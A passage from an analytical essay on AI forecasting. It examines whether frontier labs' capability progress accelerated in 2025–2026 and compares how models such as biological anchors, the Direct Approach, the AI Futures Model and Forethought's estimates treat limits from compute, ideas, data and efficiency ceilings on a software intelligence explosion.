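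Anthropic's researchers may get far more from internal models than the median OpenAI researcher gets from coding agents, AI may be responsible for less than 80% of the acceleration, or labour may matter more than these formulas assume. If labour does matter more, that would weaken the case that experiment compute is a tight bottleneck. With the evidence redacted, the public figures don't strongly support any of the three explanations.

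### A single jump or a steeper trend

How long an acceleration lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose a company's capability index has been rising 15 points a year. A one-off jump of 10 points puts the company eight months ahead of its old trend, and that lead doesn't grow. If the slope instead doubles to 30 points a year, the company is one year ahead after one year and two years ahead after two.

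Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight types of curve to earlier results and tested how well each predicted later ones. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these measures, the results were best described by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and also improved about two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

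Epoch's data end too early to assess the events of 2026, but they show that a change in training methods can speed up progress for well over a year. This could happen, for example, if developers start with very little reinforcement learning and increase it quickly. If reinforcement learning began at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold a year relative to it, the two would be equal after two years, leaving much less room for further growth of that kind. Progress would be faster during those two years, but the higher rate would depend on an input that couldn't keep growing as fast.

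Anthropic's acceleration could be a later instance of the speedup OpenAI had when it introduced reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series whose later posts discuss METR's assessment, points out that the steeper industry trend of 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's own trend did not steepen until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. If the first change came from reinforcement learning and the second from AI agents, one might expect the frontier to have sped up twice, to four times its original pace. Instead, each company has sped up once, by about 2×, at different times.

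This account explains two similar events with one cause, and it fits the lack of a new break in the capability indices in early 2026. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents were doubling the pace of research generally, improvement in OpenAI's models should have accelerated again. That argument isn't decisive, because help from agents could have offset fading gains from reinforcement learning.

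The main reason for doubt is that METR saw data on compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning and still thought AI assistance was the larger cause. METR also thought other factors helped start the acceleration, so reinforcement learning could have raised the slope in late 2025 and AI assistance could have kept it high. But an Anthropic researcher in METR's report, quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), favoured an explanation based on a factor other than AI, and Anthropic redacted what that factor was.

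How much of the change was a jump can't be determined from the AECI scores. According to Mowshowitz, the scores for public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Including the internal models rules out that pattern. dprkay replotted the scores and found that they fit a jump with Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The figure is 1.69 if the slope changes ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to allow time for researchers to benefit from it.

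| Trend | When it steepened | Later slope relative to earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three capability measures, many developers | With reasoning models | 2–3×, plus a jump | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's best models | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2× | nostalgebraist |
| Anthropic's best models | Late 2025 | About 2× | nostalgebraist |
| Anthropic, including internal models | October 2025 | 1.9× | METR |
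| Anthropic, including internal models | With Mythos | 1.63×, plus a jump | dprkay |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1× | Cotra and Denain |

A one-time jump with no change in slope now looks unlikely for Anthropic. The public evidence supports a slope perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as steep as the old one, but it has lasted only about a year and may not continue. dprkay lists several other possible contributors, including hiring, which two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned as a major factor. The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again. Spending on AI agents per researcher can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

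### Which constraints the record tests

The evidence argues most strongly against the view that algorithmic progress was already near a ceiling in 2026. If little improvement had still been possible, neither company could have lowered its pretraining loss so quickly, however much it spent. The evidence doesn't show where a more distant ceiling might be.

It also counts against the view that the growing scarcity of ideas was already outweighing the growth in research effort. But r could still be low, because larger compute budgets and rapidly improving AI agents could have raised research input enough to speed up progress even with an r of 0.7. To estimate r, forecasters would need the figures for algorithmic progress and AI labour that Anthropic redacted.

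METR's finding about training compute weakens the claim that recent acceleration depended on training runs growing faster. Scale-dependent methods could still matter, because their benefits depend on the level of training compute as well as its growth. Neither company has tried to sustain its progress for a year at a fixed scale.

Progress on tasks with hard-to-specify goals remains almost untested. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and the three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on that setting in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning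 models, so it could easily have missed a change. Still, the results are consistent with this constraint, which would make progress faster on easily checked tasks than on others.

The record contains even less evidence about whether data slowed progress, because neither company published how its training data or its spending on data changed. Norms have had little time to affect progress. Anthropic's pretraining delay, for example, began only in late November 2026.

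Experiment compute is the most important untested constraint for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. Anthropic's progress sped up while its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, and progress could still slow sharply if that growth stopped.

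## How forecasting models represent the limits

A slowdown in compute would delay some forecasts much more than others, depending on how they represent the limits. Suppose a target ability needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best model has. If training compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, reaching the target takes:

ln 1,000 / (ln 4 + ln 3) = 2.8 years

The table shows how the date changes under other assumptions, for this target and for one that needs a million times as much effective compute. All the numbers are illustrative.

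| Assumption | Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Years to 1,000× | Years to 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new limit | 4× | 3× | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Efficiency grows at half the rate, in logarithms | 4× | 1.7× | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Only 10× of efficiency remains to be gained | 4× | 3×, then none | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Efficiency stops growing now | 4× | None | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Compute slows, efficiency unaffected | 2× | 3× | 3.9 | 7.7 |
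| Compute slows, efficiency slows in proportion | 2× | 1.7× | 5.6 | 11.1 |

A 10× ceiling on efficiency gains delays the nearer target less than a halved growth rate does, because efficiency still grows at full speed for the first two years. The ceiling causes the longer delay for the more distant target. Slower compute growth delays the nearer target by about one year if efficiency is independent of compute, and by almost three years if efficiency depends on it.

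### Extrapolating efficiency by date

The simplest models treat algorithmic progress as a trend that continues over time, whatever happens to research. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the best-known example. It estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI from several comparisons with the human brain and its evolution, then forecast when a developer could afford that much. It assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years until the total reduction reached a cap. The halving time represented a rate limit, and the cap represented a ceiling.

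Cotra's halving time now looks too long. Halving the requirement every two and a half years is an efficiency gain of about 1.3× a year, while the most widely cited estimate for language models is about 3×. Over six years, the slower rate gives a total gain of about 5× and the faster one about 730×. A faster rate also makes the cap more important, because efficiency reaches it sooner. Efficiency would reach a cap of 100×, for example, in about 17 years at Cotra's rate but in about four at 3× a year.

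Cotra's report gave 2050 as its median date for transformative AI, and two years later she revised the date to 2040. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, still describes the general approach as surprisingly successful. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared the processing speed of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s.

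Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a forecasting model from 2023, uses a scaling law instead of the brain. It estimates how much compute a model would need to write scientific papers that expert judges could hardly tell from human work. Three parameters represent algorithmic progress:

- **Rate.** Epoch AI took this from image recognition. Its description gives 0.4 factors of ten a year, or 2.5×, but the published equations use an average of 0.55, or 3.5×.
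- **Transfer multiplier.** This adjusts the rate for the difference between image recognition and transformative AI. Its median is 0.66, which reduces 3.5× a year to about 2.3×.
- **Limit.** This caps the total gain. The median is about 160,000×, and the 80% interval runs from a little under 200× to about a trillion.

Epoch AI based the transfer multiplier and the limit on a poll of its own staff, so both are mostly judgement. If v is the gain that the trend would give without a limit and M is the limit, the model's gain is:

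M · (1 − e^(−v/M))

With a limit of 100,000×, the model gives about 9,500× when the trend alone would give 10,000×, so the limit has almost no effect until the last factor of ten. At 2.3× a year from 2022, the trend would reach the median limit around 2036, but the model's median date for transformative AI is 2029. The limit therefore mainly affects simulations in which transformative AI arrives late, which is one reason the 90th percentile is as late as 2084.

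The Direct Approach also limits spending on training runs to a share of the world economy, but slower spending doesn't slow algorithmic progress in the model. It counts gains from specialised chips and shorter number formats separately, as hardware improvements, and caps most of them at 250×. Few other models have a separate limit for chip-specific gains. Epoch AI presents the results as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view.

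### Making progress depend on research

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model bases its training requirement on the same comparisons as Cotra's report, but uses the idea-production equation for algorithmic progress. AI systems provide part of the research input, so the model includes the feedback from better AI to faster research.

The model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. An important parameter is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of these tasks and AI that can do all of them. If effective compute grows 12× a year, crossing a 10,000× gap takes 3.7 years and crossing a 100× gap takes less than two years. These times would be shorter if partial automation speeds up research. Tasks with goals that are hard to specify would widen the gap.

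With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI with a similar structure, gives 2034. Updating the data moved the takeoff model's date by about as much as Cotra moved hers, so even a forecast based on a detailed model of research can be wrong if it misjudges the current rate of progress.

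### Estimating the ceiling

Under the scaling law, loss falls by smaller and smaller amounts as effective compute grows and never reaches the irreducible loss, E, so E does not set a ceiling on efficiency. With the refitted constants, each tenfold reduction in the loss above E takes about 360,000 times as much effective compute.

The human brain is a more useful comparison because it shows that learning can be very efficient. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take about 10^28 FLOP to train, and estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. If the two are equally capable, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought uses a range of 100 to 1 million times to allow for errors in both figures.

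The gap could be smaller. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. If training the first AI to automate research took 10^26 FLOP, matching human learning would require only a further 100× gain in efficiency.

Human learning is probably not the best possible either. Forethought lists several ways to improve on it and guesses how much each would add:

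| Possible improvement on human learning | Guess |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10× to 100,000× |
| A larger share of learning time on relevant material | 3× to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able | 3× to 10× |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3× to 30× |
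| Direct communication between AI systems | 3× to 10× |

Multiplying these improvements gives 4 to 14 factors of ten. Forethought reduces the upper figure to 10 because some of the improvements may overlap. Adding the distance to human learning gives 6 to 16 factors of ten. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, about 10× a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

The first row has the widest range and the weakest basis. Forethought notes that the optimal ratio under the Chinchilla scaling law is about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, while the brain has around 10^14 connections and receives perhaps 10^9 "data points" in 30 years, counting one per second. If the law applied to brains, a smaller model trained on more data could match a brain while using about 40,000 times less compute.

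But under the refitted law, that smaller model would have about 0.3 billion parameters and train on 7 billion tokens. It would be smaller than the full version of GPT-2, which is plainly less capable than a person. Either a second of human experience contains far more information than a token, or the brain follows a different law. Forethought acknowledges that the brain's best balance could be completely different. Without this row, the lower estimate of the total falls from 6 to 5 factors of ten, and the range above human learning becomes about 3 to 9 before any correction for overlap.

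Past progress provides only a weak check. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Even Forethought's lower estimate spans about twice as many doublings as this well-documented case.

Physical limits guarantee that software progress has a ceiling. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, points out that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. But the number is so large that the argument gives no useful estimate of the ceiling. The note also distinguishes limits on software from limits on chip technology and chip production. Reaching the software ceiling would not end AI progress if developers could still make better chips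 or more of them.

Models also differ in how early a ceiling starts to slow progress. In the Direct Approach, efficiency grows at nearly full speed until it is close to the limit. In Forethought's simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress stops accelerating. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude above the starting efficiency, this happens after a gain of about 70×, although efficiency continues to rise. Nobody has evidence to choose between these assumptions, and the choice affects how long an explosion lasts as much as the height of the ceiling does.

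### A forecast with slower compute growth

None of the ceilings above captures what happens if algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues modelled that case in 2025, using experiment compute as the only input to the idea-production equation. Under steady growth, efficiency then grows r times as fast as experiment compute. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, effective compute grows at the rate:

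g + r·g = (1 + r)·g

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of effective compute, whatever the value of r. The last row of the worked forecast uses this assumption.

To predict abilities, Whitfill's team assumed that METR's time horizon follows a power law in effective compute. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, time horizon would then grow exponentially, as METR observed from 2019 to 2025. The team tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Straight lines with a single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation in (log) time horizon within each family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for how well each model's parameters and data were balanced. The team calls the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it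 comes from only two families and the line seems to flatten near the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, AI reaches a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stays on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer because AI is further from this milestone when the slowdown begins, so more of the remaining growth happens at the slower rate.

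These delays are calculated as if research labour made no difference. An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. Hiring could plausibly slow along with compute, because the same investment pays for both, and the delay would then be the same. If hiring continues at its old rate, the delay is shorter. The worked forecast can be adjusted for this by assuming that labour and experiment compute have equal weight and had been growing equally fast. If only compute then slows, the target takes 4.6 years, between the 3.9 for independent efficiency and the 5.6 for full dependence.

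Because the assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, the forecast can't be evidence against one. It is most useful as a scenario in which experiments are the bottleneck and investment slows.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's own model, from December 2025, combines most of these elements. It extrapolates METR's time horizon, rather than comparing AI with the brain, to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace all the coding staff at a leading AI company. The model then simulates how AI takes over the rest of the research.

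Research effort in the model depends on how many useful experiments a company can run and on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The number of useful experiments depends on coding labour and experiment compute. These are mild complements, with a median ρ of about −0.16 in the two-input formula, so faster coding helps less and less when chips are scarce. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so progress can speed up on a fixed stock of chips.

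The AI Futures Project therefore asks whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating, which it calls a "taste-only singularity". Suppose taste doubles m times each time effective compute doubles. With training compute, experiments and coding held fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(m − β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. Progress accelerated in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before.

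The parameter m is hard to estimate. The group based it partly on how quickly AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on other measures, but research taste may improve at a different rate.

The model replaced an earlier one that the group had used for *AI 2027*, and the revision shows how much a missing constraint can matter. With median settings, the date for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, moved back by about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031:

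| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research, and less help from early AI systems | 2 years |
| Experiment compute as an input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Other parameter estimates | 1 year |

The group says these changes came mostly from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. In the old version, AI systems that doubled research productivity permanently doubled the growth rate of efficiency. With diminishing returns, such a doubling speeds up progress only temporarily.

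The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put present uplift at 2×, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20×. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

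The result is sensitive to present uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04× comes from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downward. With that value, the same calculation gives almost four years. Kokotajlo's estimates from uplift, revenue and time horizon produced nearly the same date, which he counts as a reason for more confidence. However, the three estimates aren't fully independent, because the same person chose the inputs for all three.

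An extrapolation of uplift accounts for constraints only to the extent that they have already affected the trend. For example, if poor judgement has made agents less useful, measured uplift is already lower. But another forecaster warns that growth could slow if judgement and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill and become the bottleneck.

The update also made the model simulate training runs, because a better method has no effect until a company trains an AI system with it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still has no separate limit on data, and assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, adds time to the forecast by judgement to account for this. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out regulation and voluntary slowdowns.

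METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives similar results with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If compute and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 in the median case. In most simulations, AI efficiency rises by 1,000× to 10,000,000× by 2035. If less than 1,000× of improvement remains, most of these simulations are ruled out, so the limit could matter within ten years.

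### The condition for an explosion

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) sets out what companies would have to measure to tell whether progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Unlike the AI Futures Model, it gives no dates.

The condition follows from the idea-production equation. Suppose that whenever efficiency doubles, better AI raises research input by s doublings, with the stock of chips fixed. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ·s − β), and progress accelerates if:

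r · s > 1

The earlier threshold of r = 1 applies when s is 1. With a fixed stock of experiment compute and s equal to a third, the threshold is 3.

The paper splits s into two quantities that are easier to measure: how much capability rises with efficiency, and how much research input rises with capability. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 (a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm) adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the paper assumes that efficiency has the same effect. If r is 1, each point must then raise research input by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if that upgrade alone had made its research 15% more productive.

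The paper estimates the actual effect at about 9% a point. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the paper spreads that gain over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025. It describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high. If the true factor were 2, the effect would be only 4% a point.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. The paper assumes that efficiency and research input both grow 3× a year, which gives an r of 1. If efficiency instead grows 10× a year, Ho's best guess for all of training, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. An effect of 9% would then be enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but 4% would not. The paper's finding that the feedback is still too weak is therefore plausible but very uncertain.

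Another method in the paper uses spending to estimate the effect of capability on research input. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, this effect equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, multiplied by how much a capability point increases the value of each system's work. In older data, that increase is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI systems would have to take at least half of all research spending for the effect to reach 15%. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not report how large it had become.

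Forethought's estimate of r shows how several constraints move a forecast towards the threshold. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition and adjusts it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
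| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its ceiling | 1.2 |

The last three steps reduce r from 4 to 1.2, and Forethought's full range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. The size of each step is largely a matter of judgement. To account for experiment compute, Forethought reduces r by only a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill divide it by three. Using Ho and Whitfill's correction in the fourth row would leave r at about 1.3, and the next step would reduce it to 0.75. Whether an explosion is likely therefore depends heavily on how much the need for experiments limits research.

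Progress above the threshold accelerates, but not necessarily explosively. In Forethought's model, each doubling takes 2^(p·(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p describes how much faster progress gets when the number of AI researchers rises. The median value of p is 0.3, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work and share a fixed stock of compute. With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report with a similar argument, that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over all the research.

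The initial jump in speed matters more during the first year. Forethought expects software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast once AI automates all AI research, with a median of 8. If progress stayed eight times as fast, one year would bring eight years of software progress. Forethought assumes that software supplies half of all AI progress, so those eight years equal about four years of AI progress at the recent pace. Its simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten.

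### Short accelerations and growing budgets

An acceleration may also end because AI improves only part of the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each take half the compute, it can cut the total by at most half. Some processes also have little room to improve, such as programs that already use much of a chip's speed.

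The paper also separates "narrow" capabilities, which help with research on algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. If AI becomes much better at tasks that a program can score, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere rises slowly. Most forecasts can't represent this outcome because they use one number for capability, so they would treat faster progress on automatically scored tasks as faster progress on everything.

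Scale-dependent methods could have a similar effect. In the paper's most extreme example, better algorithms stop raising capability once they need more training compute than is available. A counterargument in the appendix is that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to grow, and that researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods. If so, past data would overstate how much progress depends on scale.

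More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This could weaken some of these constraints and let progress accelerate even if software improvements alone were too weak to cause this. It would not be a software intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips would grow, and it would be slower, because companies have to build data centres and buy power. A forecast that holds compute fixed, as Forethought's does, therefore tests whether software improvements are enough by themselves but can understate how fast AI would improve in practice.

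### Which models include each constraint

No model covers every constraint, and some models include a constraint only as a general discount or a special case. In the table, "takeoff model" means Davidson's.

| Constraint | Parameter changed | Models that include it | Models that omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcer ideas | β, and so r | Takeoff model, AI Futures Model, Forethought, Whitfill and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Biological anchors, Direct Approach |
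| Goals that are hard to specify | Discount on the rate, or lag before full automation | Biological anchors and Direct Approach (discount), takeoff model (lag), AI Futures Model (research taste), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (narrow capabilities) | Forethought, Whitfill and colleagues |
| Search costs and duplicated work | θ and λ | AI Futures Model and Forethought (duplicated work only) | Biological anchors, Direct Approach |
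| Experiment compute | s, or ρ in the two-input formula | Takeoff model, AI Futures Model, Forethought, Whitfill and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Biological anchors, Direct Approach |
| Training time | Delay before a new method takes effect | AI Futures Model (since 2026), Forethought (one version) | Biological anchors, Direct Approach, Whitfill and colleagues |
| Data | r, or a separate input | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | AI Futures Model, Forethought, Whitfill and colleagues |
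| Scale-dependent methods | r | Forethought, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (appendix) | Biological anchors, Direct Approach, Whitfill and colleagues |
| Chip-specific methods | Cap on hardware gains | Direct Approach | AI Futures Model, Forethought, Whitfill and colleagues |
| Ceiling on total efficiency | Remaining gain | Biological anchors, Direct Approach, AI Futures Model, Forethought | Whitfill and colleagues |
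| Norms and rules | Separate scenario | None by default, though the AI Futures Model can simulate limits on compute | All, in their main forecasts |
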